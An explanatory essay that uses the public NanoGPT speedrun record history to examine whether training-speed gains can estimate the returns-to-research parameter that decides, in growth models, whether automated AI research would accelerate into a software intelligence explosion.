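# What training-speed records show about diminishing returns to AI research

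## Training-speed records and the returns-to-research parameter

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time on fixed hardware. It started from a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and other contributors used in May 2024 to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Their run took 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Contestants have been cutting the time ever since, and in October 2026 Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, reported a time of 6.7 seconds.

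Every record in the speedrun is public, with a date, a description and almost always its code, which makes the records useful for studying how much progress research produces. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. It noted that the work resembles real research on pretraining, the long first stage of building a language model. Some of the results are also used elsewhere. Muon, an optimizer (a rule for updating a model's weights in training) that first appeared in the speedrun in October 2024, has since been used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

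The early records took minutes off the training time, and most of the later ones took off a second or two. Whether this shows diminishing returns to research depends on the unit of measurement and on how much work went into each record. The answer also matters outside the contest because, in the standard models, a single parameter, the returns to research, determines whether progress would speed up or slow to a stop if AI systems did AI research.

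### What a record has to achieve

The contest's rules are in the README of its GitHub repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*. A contestant trains a model on FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, until its validation loss is 3.28 or lower. Validation loss measures the model's prediction error on text it has not trained on. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each correct next token (a word or part of a word). At a loss of 3.28, the geometric mean of those probabilities is about 1 in 27. Keller Jordan, who set up the repository, chose 3.28 to match Karpathy's result.

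Karpathy's model had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns. No rule requires later entries to be that size, and one of the 2026 records in Brunborg's list includes a lookup table with 84.6 million rows.

Contestants may not change the stream of training and validation tokens, but they may change how many tokens the model processes at once and how it attends to them. In January 2025 one contributor reached 2.77 minutes, faster than the record at the time, by swapping the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. The README lists this run as interesting but outside the rules. Jordan also banned extra compiler settings after record 21, because they can save a few seconds of training but add more than half an hour of preparation, which does not count towards the time. According to the README, "anything and everything" else is fair game, including the architecture,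 the optimizer, the numerical precision and the low-level code that runs on the chips.

A record also has to pass a statistical test, because the same code ends at a slightly different loss each time it runs and a contestant could get under 3.28 by luck. Contestants must submit enough runs to show that their average loss meets the target at a significance level of p < 0.01, meaning that runs this good would occur less than 1% of the time if the true average were above 3.28. Jordan waives the test for changes that only make the same computation run faster, and an error went unnoticed as a result. Later testing found that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, had an average loss of 3.281. Jordan thought the most likely cause was a change he had made while re-timing an earlier record, and he let all four records stand.

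The official times partly reflect how runs are timed and recorded. According to an older copy of the README, Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, new timing rules in February 2025 moved record 21 from 2.93 to 3.00 minutes without any new idea. Because machines differ slightly in speed, contributors also re-run the standing record on their own hardware and measure their gain against that. In an example from METR's July note on the speedrun (2026), the record stood at 86.10 seconds, the contributor's re-run of it took 86.74, and the new code took 86.22. The maintainer subtracted the difference of 0.52 seconds from the official time and entered 85.58. A single late record is thus a difference of about half a second between noisy measurements, so an analyst can learn very little from one and needs a run of twenty or thirty to get a useful trend.

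The contest also has a medium track, with a target loss of 2.92. Karpathy's baseline for this track is a 350-million-parameter model, which took 5.8 hours. The first record took 29.3 minutes because Jordan scaled up the methods from the small track, so the medium curve starts with months of other people's progress already included.

A separate optimizer track counts training steps (updates of the model's weights) instead of seconds, so code that makes each step run faster doesn't improve the score. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which compares AI agents on this track, gives scores of roughly 2,700 to 3,200 steps. Most of the argument is about the record curve for the small track, which is measured in seconds.

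### Seconds and proportional gains

Record 2 combined a better-tuned learning rate with rotary embeddings, a way of encoding word order, and cut the time by 13.6 minutes, from 45 to 31.4. From May 2025 on, about thirty records together cut it by 54 seconds, from 3.0 minutes to 2.1. On a chart with seconds on the vertical axis, record 2 is a steep drop and the thirty or so later records form a nearly flat line.

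But both are cuts of 30 per cent. Either one lets the same machine do about 1.43 times as many training runs in a day, and a researcher who pays for the machine by the hour pays 30 per cent less per run.

The curve flattens because it shows progress in seconds. There were only 45 minutes to save, so the savings in seconds have to shrink however well the research goes. If every record cut the time by 10 per cent and difficulty never increased, the first would save 270 seconds, but one set at the three-minute mark would save only 18. Progress would seem to be running out on the plot even though it had got no harder.

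The speedup, A, is a safer measure. It is the starting time divided by the current record time, so A is 1 at 45 minutes and 15 at 3 minutes. Each record then counts by its proportional gain, the percentage by which it cuts the previous time. A 30 per cent cut in the time raises A by 43 per cent, since 1/0.7 is 1.43, but for the small gains of most late records the two percentages are nearly the same. Brunborg describes the October 2026 record as a larger improvement than all the others since the start of 2025 combined, which is true of the proportional gain but not of the seconds saved. The record cut the time by 83 per cent, or 33 seconds, while the others together cut it by 81 per cent, or 174 seconds.

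Training time on a particular machine seems to be a reasonable measure of efficiency on the small track, although part of the gain could come from using the chips better rather than from needing less computation. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found that the number of arithmetic operations in training fell nearly in proportion to the time on that track, with a somewhat larger gap on the medium track.

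The proportional gain measures the size of a step but not the effort behind it. Both cuts were 30 per cent, but one took a single record and the other took about thirty.

### Why r = 1 is a threshold

Models of AI progress need an estimate of how much research each further improvement takes. A software intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating AI progress in which AI systems improve AI software, with no growth in hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes two opposing forces. Better software provides more and better AI researchers, who improve the software further. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers the case in which the first force is stronger and years of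 advances happen in months or less.

To weigh the forces against each other, most authors borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of ideas in an economy. In the notation of Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, it is

(dA/dt)/A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

- A is the efficiency of the software. For the speedrun it would be the speedup.
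- dA/dt is the rate at which A rises over time. Dividing it by A turns it into a proportional growth rate, so much per cent per month.
- E is research effort at a given moment: how many people, or how many hours a week, go into finding improvements.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- β (beta), the difficulty exponent, governs how fast further proportional gains become more expensive as efficiency rises. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, if effort stays the same.
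- λ (lambda), the parallel exponent, governs how much the pace rises when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling E multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. If λ is below 1, twice the people get less than twice the progress, for instance because they duplicate each other's work.

The returns-to-research parameter is the ratio r = λ/β. Each time efficiency doubles, progress becomes harder by a factor of 2^β, so a field must multiply its research effort by 2^(1/r) to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. That means about 41 per cent more effort at r = 2, twice as much at r = 1, and four times as much at r = 0.5. When effort grows at a steady rate, r is also, in the long run, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

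As long as humans do the research, nothing special happens at r = 1. A lower value just means that the field has to hire faster. The threshold appears when AI systems do all of the work, because effort then depends on efficiency. If the hardware is fixed and the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. In symbols E = cA, where c stands for the stock of computing power. Putting this into the equation gives

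(dA/dt)/A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

The sign of λ − β determines how the growth rate of A changes as A rises. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises with A, so progress speeds up. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. If r is exactly 1, the extra researchers just offset the extra difficulty, and A grows at a constant rate.

If, for illustration, λ = 1 and β = 0.5, then r = 2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1.41, so the next doubling takes only 71 per cent as long. If the first takes a year, all the doublings together take less than three and a half years, however many there are. This is what Epoch AI means by growth that diverges in finite time. If β is 2 instead, r = 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. No author expects growth to become literally infinite. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually drop below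 1 because there are physical limits to software efficiency, so growth accelerates only for as long as r stays above 1.

The same condition appears under several names. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it the condition for a "software-only singularity". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits it into two requirements, one for making AI systems cheaper to run and one for making them more capable, and an explosion needs both. The definition of r also varies. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defines it as 1 + λ − β. The threshold is still 1, but other values can differ from those under the usual definition. The example with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 has an r of 2 in the usual definition and 1.5 in Ord's.

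The model also treats research as pure thinking, but AI researchers spend much of their time and money on experiments, which need chips. Epoch AI warns that the model overstates the case for an explosion unless software progress makes the necessary experiments much cheaper.

### Can the record curve give r?

The speedrun measures A about as well as one could hope, apart from the small timing problems above, but it doesn't measure effort. Nobody logged hours, and METR notes that the record contains only the ideas that worked, not the failed attempts. To estimate r from the record curve, an analyst needs a stand-in for effort, and the choice of stand-in can change the result.

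The two cuts of 30 per cent show how much the value of r depends on the work behind each record. One began at a speedup of 1 and the other at a speedup of 15. With λ set to 1, the equation implies that the later cut should have taken 15^β times as much effort as the earlier one. If every record took the same amount of work, the ratio of effort is about 30, which makes β roughly 1.26 and r about 0.8. If record 2 took four times the work of a typical late record, the ratio drops to 7.5 and r rises to about 1.3, on the other side of the threshold. If instead a typical late record took four times the work of record 2, r is below 0.6. Two points are too few to estimate r, but the same record times are compatible with all three values.

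There is reason to doubt that each record took the same amount of work. METR classes most of the first twenty records as imports or adaptations of outside techniques, such as the rotary embeddings in record 2. If the hours spent inventing those techniques count towards the records, the early gains took much more work than they appear to, and r goes up.

Even a complete log of hours would not determine r, because r depends on λ as well as β. If the number of people working stayed about the same throughout, the rising effort needed for each proportional gain gives β but not λ. Estimating λ would require observing how the pace changes when many more people join. Setting λ to 1, as above, assumes that nobody duplicates anyone else's work. If λ is 0.5, the same β gives half the r, and the 1.3 in the example becomes 0.67.

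## What record curve each value of the parameter predicts

If every contributor to the speedrun had logged their hours, an analyst could compare the real records with the curve of speed against effort that each value of r predicts. All of these curves flatten when plotted as training time in seconds, and on all of them each further proportional gain takes more work than the last, so neither feature can be used to tell whether r is above or below 1.

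### From the equation to a curve

The calculation is simplest when λ = 1. Let S be the running total of effort since the contest began. In a short time dt the total rises by dS = E · dt, and putting this into the growth equation gives

dA/dS = θ · A^(1−β)

Calendar time has dropped out. Ten people working for one week achieve as much as one person working for ten weeks. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, solve the general equation by collecting the terms in A on one side and integrating. For λ = 1 and a starting speedup of 1, their solution becomes

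A^β = 1 + βθ · S

The quantity 1/(βθ) is an amount of effort, which we can call S0. Since r = 1/β when λ = 1, raising both sides to the power r gives

A = (1 + S/S0)^r

S0 is the effort that had already gone into the starting point, or the work it would have taken to get from zero efficiency to the 45-minute program if the same law had held throughout. For the speedrun, that would have to include Karpathy's code, the design of GPT-2 and a good deal of earlier research on neural networks. Nobody can add this up, so in practice an analyst has to estimate the constant S0 from the curve itself. Once S is much larger than S0, each doubling of total effort doubles the speedup r times.

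If a group of constant size works at a steady rate, S grows in proportion to calendar time and the speedup grows as a power of time, which is slower than exponential growth however large r is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also notes that in this model, growing difficulty rules out even exponential progress when the number of researchers is fixed. So if the same few dozen people keep working on the speedrun and the percentage gain per month shrinks, the records show that β is above zero but don't show whether r is above 1.

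### The cost of the next 1 per cent

A more practical way to use the curve is to ask what the next 1 per cent of speed costs. Differentiating the formula gives

dA/A = r · dS/(S0 + S)

Each further 1 per cent gain in speed therefore takes extra effort equal to 1/r per cent of all the effort so far, including S0. That is 0.5 per cent if r = 2 and 2 per cent if r = 0.5. Because S0 + S equals S0 · A^(1/r), the effort needed for a 1 per cent gain rises in proportion to A^(1/r). Each doubling of speed multiplies it by 4 if r = 0.5, by 2 if r = 1 and by about 1.4 if r = 2.

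The table follows the three cases from a speedup of 1 to 16, which in the speedrun means from 45 minutes to 2.8. It assumes that a team of fixed size takes one day to make the first 1 per cent gain, and it gives all effort in days of that team's work.

| Speedup | Record time (minutes) | Next 1%, r = 0.5 | Next 1%, r = 1 | Next 1%, r = 2 | Total so far, r = 0.5 | Total so far, r = 1 | Total so far, r = 2 |
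|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 150 | 100 | 83 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 750 | 300 | 200 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 64 | 8 | 2.8 | 3,150 | 700 | 366 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 256 | 16 | 4 | 12,750 | 1,500 | 600 |

If the work never got any harder, the team would reach a speedup of 16 after about 277 days. At r = 2 it takes 600 days, and by then each 1 per cent gain takes four times as long as it did at the start. The easy gains have gone by that point, but r = 2 is still well above the threshold, and progress would speed up if AI systems took over the work.

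The apparent conflict comes from the unit used to measure returns. At every value of r in the table, a day's work saves fewer and fewer seconds and raises speed by a smaller and smaller percentage. But the amount of speed it adds, measured in multiples of the starting speed, can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on r. At a speedup of 16, a 1 per cent gain adds sixteen times as much speed as it did at the start. If r = 2, that gain takes only four times as much work, so a day's work adds four times as much speed as it did at the start. If r = 0.5, the gain takes 256 times as much work, so a day's work adds a sixteenth as much speed. If r = 1, a day's work adds the same amount of speed as it did at the start.

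This last measure determines whether progress accelerates, because with a fixed stock of chips, extra AI researchers come only from extra speed. "Diminishing returns" ordinarily means that each proportional gain is harder than the one before, which requires only that β is above zero. To show that progress would fade, an analyst would need evidence that each doubling of speed takes more than twice the research effort of the previous doubling (still assuming λ = 1).

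### When the output does the research

If AI systems do all of the work, E rises in proportion to A. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares efficiency gains in this case to population growth among automated researchers. The last row of the table shows the pace. The next 1 per cent would take the original team 256 days if r = 0.5, 16 days if r = 1 and 4 days if r = 2. The team is now 16 times as large, so it needs 16 days, one day and a quarter of a day respectively.

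In general, the time for the next 1 per cent gain is proportional to the research effort it requires, A^(1/r), divided by the size of the team, A, which gives A^(1/r − 1). If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each gain takes less time than the last.

The team reaches a speedup of 16 after 1,500 days at r = 0.5, after 277 days at r = 1 and after 150 days at r = 2. At r = 2 the formula gives an infinite speedup on day 200. At r = 0.5 the speedup rises by the same amount every 100 days, so its percentage growth rate falls, but it keeps rising and reaches 16 in less than an eighth of the 12,750 days that a team of constant size would need. A value of r below 1 is therefore an argument against runaway acceleration, but a much weaker one against a large one-off gain from automating research.

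Both r and λ affect how strongly progress speeds up or slows down. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) derive that each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Their p is λ multiplied by a factor for the share of research progress that comes from thinking rather than from experiments, and their central value for p is 0.3. Chan and colleagues leave experiments out and use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39.

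With those values, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, and the pace of progress rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, that takes about 17 months. If r stays at 1.39 but p is 0.3, each doubling takes 94 per cent as long as the last, and the pace rises tenfold after about 40 doublings, which amount to a trillionfold gain in efficiency. In both cases r is above 1, but few people would call the second an explosion.

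Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study a version of the model in which improvements arrive one at a time and at random, as records do. The threshold is still r = 1, but the date of the explosion is random. They also calculate how many improvements an observer would have to see to tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth, which depends on the size of each improvement. The late speedrun records averaged about 1.2 per cent each. With gains of that size and the values of λ and β that Chan and colleagues use, the formula gives about 115 improvements for a 5 per cent error rate, more than the 82 speedrun records METR counted in all from May 2024 to April 2026. The calculation also assumes an ideal observer, who knows the initial pace and exactly how strong an acceleration to look for.

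These models also assume that a gain in efficiency enlarges the workforce as soon as someone finds it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes self-sustaining acceleration, where AI systems speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs, from an intelligence explosion, where capabilities go to infinity in finite time. In the simple model, r > 1 produces both. Li and colleagues show that any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it rules out the explosion. If r is above 1, progress still accelerates, and in the long run the total number of doublings grows by a factor of r in each delay period. With r = 2 and a one-month delay, ten doublings by the end of one month would become about twenty by the end of the next.

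The need for chips to run experiments weakens the feedback further. If thinking and computing contribute equally to research, as Davidson and Houlden assume, then doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips increases research input by only 41 per cent. This halves r, so a field with r = 2 is exactly at the threshold. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a more restrictive case, in which researchers are a poor substitute for chips. The fixed stock of chips then sets a maximum on research input, and growth can accelerate without limit only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. Under that condition, human researchers alone would already have caused an explosion.

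### Effort from before the contest

Going from a curve back to r is harder than going from r to a curve, even with a perfect log of hours. The log starts when the contest starts, so it leaves out S0. An analyst who plots the logarithm of A against the logarithm of S, and takes the slope for r, gets a number that is too low. Taking logarithms of A = (1 + S/S0)^r and differentiating gives the slope at any point of the plot:

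slope = r · S/(S + S0)

When the contestants' work S equals S0, the slope is half of r. When S is nine times S0, the slope is 90 per cent of r. The slope falls furthest below r when r is high, because the speedup is then already large by the time S reaches S0. At a speedup of 16, the slope is almost exactly 0.5 for r = 0.5, 0.94 for r = 1, and 1.5 for r = 2.

The problem gets worse if the analyst starts the count partway through. Suppose an analyst decides that the early records relied mostly on borrowed ideas, resets both the speedup and the hours to their starting values at the three-minute mark, and follows the records down to 90 seconds. S0 now includes all the work that went into reaching three minutes. Over that one doubling of speed, the slope cannot rise above 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, whatever the true value of r. It ends at 0.5 if r = 1 and at 0.67 if r = 10. An analyst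 who mistook this slope for r would therefore always conclude that returns are below the threshold.

Erdil and colleagues recommend choosing a starting point so early that its efficiency is negligible compared with later efficiency. They add that it is difficult to know how early is early enough, because that depends on β, the parameter being estimated. The alternative is to estimate S0 together with r, but a short stretch of records is not enough to determine the two values separately. While S is small compared with S0, the curve is very close to an exponential with rate r/S0, so doubling both constants leaves it almost unchanged.

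Using the hours needed for a 1 per cent gain in speed avoids most of this difficulty. The calculation requires only the hours spent between consecutive records, not the total, so S0 drops out. METR uses this rule to interpret contributors' reports of their hours. Its weakness is that different values of r give similar predictions over a short range. After a single doubling of speed, the hours per 1 per cent gain predicted by r = 1 and r = 2 differ by a factor of 1.4, which is less than the likely error in anyone's memory of how long a record took. After four doublings they differ by a factor of four. But four doublings of the speedrun include the early records, which used imported techniques, and an analyst who leaves out the hours spent inventing those techniques will again get an r that is too low.

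### How many people worked at once

If λ is not 1, A^β rises with the sum of E^λ over time instead of with total hours. With λ = 0.5, a hundred people working for one day make as much progress as one person working for ten days, although they put in ten times the hours.

If the number of people stays constant, the curve still has the shape (1 + S/S0) raised to a power, but the power is 1/β, which equals r/λ. A fitted power of 2 therefore means r = 2 if λ is 1, but r = 1.2 if λ is 0.6. Davidson and Houlden assume that λ is 0.6, though they say they know of no good evidence for that value.

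A growing number of contributors helps distinguish λ from β only if its growth rate varies. When effort and efficiency both rise exponentially, every pair of λ and β with the same ratio r fits the data equally well. Such data can therefore place a field above or below the threshold, but they cannot show how quickly progress would accelerate.

Erdil and colleagues ran into this problem with figures for the United States economy from 1948 to 2014. Productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 years of data held only about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, so they could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that adding researchers made no difference. They got a more precise estimate for Stockfish, an open-source chess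 engine, of 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08, because its testing effort and its efficiency moved less closely together.

A similar estimate for the speedrun would need to count everyone who was trying each month, including those who never set a record. Even that might mislead, because contributors choose when to join. If Muon attracted people by making easy gains available, progress would be faster in the busy months because gains were easier, not because more people were working, and the estimate of λ would be too high. Erdil and colleagues raise the same worry about their chess estimate and found no satisfactory way to correct for it.

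### A floor under the time

The formula lets A grow for ever, but no program can train a model in zero seconds. Suppose there is a shortest possible time F, and that research reduces only the part of the time T above it, following the same law as before. Even with S0 counted in full, the slope of the curve is then

slope = r · (T − F)/T

With a floor of 5 seconds, the slope is 97 per cent of r when the record is three minutes, 94 per cent when it is 85 seconds, and 50 per cent when it is 10 seconds. For the first thirtyfold speedup, the records would be nearly the same as in a contest with no floor. After that, the slope would drop quickly, and at a record of 10 seconds a field with r = 2 would look like one with r = 1, even though research was as productive as before.

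So a steady curve is not evidence that the floor is far away, and a flattening curve may mean that the floor is near rather than that r is low. The October 2026 speedrun record shows that the floor for the task as a whole is at most 6.7 seconds. When the record stood at about 85 seconds, the floor was therefore at most 8 per cent of the time, too little to have distorted the slope much. A particular family of methods can have a higher floor, however, and if all the contestants work within it, their gains will dwindle until someone tries a different approach.

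The same uncertainty affects models of an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that an S-shaped curve that ends in a plateau can follow explosive growth very closely until it nears its limit. Davidson and Houlden include a limit by lowering r by a fixed amount with every doubling of software, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, their central estimate, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the available doublings, and progress slows over the remaining five sixths. If r starts at 2, progress accelerates for the first half of the doublings.

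## How the NanoGPT record fell, and where it jumped

In the first eight months of the speedrun, contributors made training 15 times as fast. In the eight months from July 2025 to March 2026, they doubled its speed, and over the next six months they increased it by about a quarter. Two records in the autumn of 2026 then together made training ten times as fast in roughly a month.

The table divides the small track's history into phases. The times up to January 2025 come from the copy of the README at Ecosyste.ms, and the later ones come from Brunborg. Brunborg's list doesn't number the records, so the record numbers after 77 come from counting its entries.

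| Period | Records | Time | Cut in time | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 2–21 | 45 min to 3.0 min | 93% | 15 |
| February to early July 2025 | 22–24 | 180.8 s to 178.0 s | 1.5% | 1.02 |
| July 2025 to March 2026 | 25–77 | 178.0 s to 86.1 s | 52% | 2.1 |
| Spring to September 2026 | 78–91 | 86.1 s to 67.6 s | 22% | 1.3 |
| Late September 2026 | 92 | 67.6 s to 39.9 s | 41% | 1.7 |
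| 28 October 2026 | 93 | 39.9 s to 6.7 s | 83% | 6.0 |

The second row starts slightly above three minutes because of the new timing rules and a newer version of the PyTorch software library.

In the first phase, speed doubled about every two months. By the summer of 2026, a doubling would have taken nearly a year and a half. Seven records each cut the time by at least a fifth, and together they produced about two thirds of the whole speedup, counted in doublings. Five of the seven date from June to November 2024, and the other two are the last two in the table. In the 22 months between, contributors set 79 records, the largest of which cut the time by 10 per cent. Whether such a long gap between large steps is surprising depends on the statistical model of record sizes.

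### Muon and FlexAttention

After record 2, in June 2024, nobody set another for four months. Then, on 4 October, Keller Jordan and Jeremy Bernstein introduced Muon, which cut the time by 21 per cent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Contributors set another eighteen records in the following sixteen weeks.

An optimizer updates a model's weights using the gradient, which shows how each weight should change to lower the loss. Adam, the usual choice, rescales each weight's update separately, while Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at a time. Any matrix can be split into independent directions, each with its own strength, and in a typical gradient a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Muon sets all the strengths to roughly 1, so the weak directions count about as much as the strong ones. If the gradient is G = USVᵀ, with the strengths in S, Muon replaces it with approximately UVᵀ.

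Computing this exactly would make each training step too slow. Muon instead applies a polynomial to the matrix five times, a method called Newton–Schulz iteration, which produces strengths between about 0.68 and 1.13. Jordan found that the inaccuracy hardly matters. He estimates in the README that a model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from each token as one trained with Adam, and that Muon adds less than 2 per cent to the running time.

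Two more records in the next two weeks improved Muon. One cut the training time by 10 per cent by refining the method, and the other cut it by 14 per cent by spreading Muon's extra computation across the eight GPUs. Together with the original record, they made training 1.63 times as fast. Contributors were still improving Muon in 2026, but by then there was much less to gain. Eight records from 2025 and 2026 that refined it, some of which also changed other things, cut the time by about 7 per cent in total.

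Muon therefore did lead to a series of further gains, but most of the progress that autumn had little to do with it. Record 5, ten days after Muon, cut the time by 32 per cent, more than Muon had. It combined four small changes to the architecture and starting weights, including a different activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer) and a normalisation step in the attention layers. None of these changes depends on Muon. Three weeks later, record 9 cut the time by 24 per cent with extra connections between layers and a few other adjustments. Progress may have been fast partly because more people had joined. Jordan set record 2 alone, and by January 2025 the README credited nine other contributors.

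The next large step came on 19 November 2024, when a contributor known as KoszarskyB used FlexAttention to cut the time by 30 per cent, from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. In an attention layer, each token draws on the tokens before it, and the amount of computation depends on how many pairs of tokens the layer compares. Until then the program had split the text into pieces of 1,024 tokens and compared every token with all the earlier ones in its piece. FlexAttention, which PyTorch's developers had just released, lets a programmer specify which pairs matter and skips the others efficiently. This let the program process about 64,000 tokens as one sequence. METR notes that although the library is sophisticated, the record mostly consisted of switching to it.

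This step also led to others, because contributors could now vary how far back each layer looked. Five days later, one of them cut the time by another 7 per cent by starting with a short attention window and lengthening it during training. Two later records, in December and January, came from changing the pattern of windows again along with other parts of the program, and cut the time by 4 and 5 per cent. In 2025 contributors replaced FlexAttention with a faster library, Flash Attention 3.

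By January 2025 the program reached the target after training on 0.73 billion tokens, while Karpathy's had needed 10 billion. It used about a fourteenth of the text and took a fifteenth of the time, so the time per token had hardly changed. Contributors had made the computation faster but had also added more of it per token, and nearly all of the 15-fold gain came from the model learning more from each token. This is consistent with *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which attributes the largest share of the speedrun's gains before 2026 to changes in architecture.

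### The quiet spell and the slow fall

From February to early July 2025, three records lowered the time only from 180.8 to 178.0 seconds. Even that gain is doubtful, because all three are among the records that later testing showed or suggested had slightly missed the target loss.

Between July and October, sixteen records cut the time to about 2 minutes and 20 seconds. Some observers had thought the contest was finished, including one who commented on Dial's (2025) essay, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, that the 15-fold gain had seemed to be the end of it.

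Larry Dial came up with most of the improvements. He did not work in AI, had been looking at language models for about six months in his spare time, and called his ideas "pretty surface level". If a newcomer could find them, the lull probably had more to do with how few people were looking than with a lack of improvements to find. It is the clearest case in the speedrun of a lull that an analyst could mistake for diminishing returns.

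These gains were smaller than the early ones. Dial lists sixteen changes and estimates that each saved between half a second and four seconds. Ten changed the model or its training and saved about 19 seconds in total, and six were engineering improvements that saved about 9. One of the largest savings came from updating the input and output layers only on every second step, which halved how often the GPUs exchanged data about some 50,000 vocabulary entries. Another change was nearly accidental. The model has a small set of single numbers that weight its connections, and training ran about a second and a half faster with 56 or 72 of them than with 64. Dial suspected that the count affected how the GPUs read memory, but he wasn't sure.

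He also changed how he looked for ideas. He argued that on a task others have already optimised, reading a paper and applying it leads to the same ideas everyone else has tried. He preferred to study what the model got right and wrong on particular pieces of text, and to test many ideas quickly, because he thought a good one usually comes after about twenty bad ones.

The record time kept falling at a similar pace, and in March 2026 it stood at 86.1 seconds (record 77). The largest single cut in this phase, 5.3 per cent, came from the Bigram Hash Embedding (record 62). This is a table of entries for pairs of neighbouring tokens, with some pairs sharing an entry. The model learns the entries in training and adds them to its internal state at each layer. Looking up a pair takes much less computation than working out the same information in the attention layers. Dial had used a simpler form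 of the idea in 2025, mixing a small amount of each token's representation into the next token's.

AI agents contributed to four records in this phase, each with a human co-contributor. These records cut training time by between 0.5 and 1.3 per cent, similar to the human records around them. One of the agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for the attention window, a bug the human contributors had missed for months.

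Progress was slower again from spring to September 2026. The time stood at about 81 seconds in April. On 11 June Wang (2026) put the record at 79.7 seconds and reported a run of 77.34 seconds by Recursive_SI, a group that uses AI to do AI research. The largest cut that summer, from 73.8 to 67.8 seconds, was 8 per cent, the biggest since December 2024. It came from several changes at once, including doing more of the arithmetic in FP8, an eight-bit number format that the GPUs can multiply faster. In July 2026 METR roughly estimated that a further 1 per cent improvement would cost $2,500 in human labour, but that estimate applies to this slow stretch and not to the jumps that came after it.

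### The change of method in September 2026

Record 92 cut the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds in late September. Contributors usually change one part of the program, but this record changed most of it. It reduced the number of layers, varied the width of the attention layers, and introduced a new set of optimizers called ANVIL. It also used FP8 for both the forward and backward passes of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

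A language model normally computes a score for every possible next token, about 50,000 of them, although nearly all are irrelevant. Early in training, the program now also uses sampled softmax, which scores only some of them. This is less exact but takes much less computation. The program also captures the whole training step as a single sequence of GPU operations and replays it, so the GPUs don't have to wait for instructions between operations.

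The remaining part is the lookup table with 84.6 million rows, which covers short runs of tokens and is a much larger relative of the Bigram Hash Embedding. Brunborg lists all these changes as one record and does not divide the 41 per cent between them. The record could be a single large idea with several small ones attached, or six or more ordinary improvements submitted together. The difference matters a good deal to an analyst who counts records, because ten separate records of 5 per cent each would have cut the time by 40 per cent, but a chart would show them as a busy month of small steps instead of a jump.

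The next entry on Brunborg's list is the October run, so nobody had published a smaller refinement of the new program before a different idea beat it. Researchers had about a month to build on the September jump, compared with about sixteen weeks between Muon and the end of the first phase.

### How n-gram hints work

Brunborg's run of 28 October builds on the observation that web text repeats itself, mostly in passages that each appear only a few times. A language model learns such passages poorly because training on one once barely changes the weights, and further training mostly undoes that change. To store a passage in its weights, the model would have to train on it many more times than a run of this length allows.

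The alternative is to look it up with an n-gram model, which *Infini-gram* (2024) describes as a classical statistical language model based on counting. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. The model has no weights to train. To predict the next token, it finds earlier places where the same few tokens occurred and counts what came after them.

Brunborg combined this with a neural network. The machine's CPUs, its general-purpose processors, had been mostly idle while the GPUs trained the model. He used them to build a table of which tokens follow each n-gram in 37 billion tokens of training text. At each position, the program looks up the most common continuations and gives them to the network as hints, and the network learns during training how much weight to give them. Long matches are rare, but the hints they produce are usually right.

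The effect is largest on text copied word for word. The validation text includes passages from *Moby-Dick*, *The Merchant of Venice* and the Book of Revelation, each of which appears between one and five times in the 37 billion tokens. On such passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, and Brunborg's has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. This means Brunborg's model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 83 to 97 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for the model without hints. But most of the total gain comes from more ordinary repetition, such as birthday wishes and the wording of advertisements.

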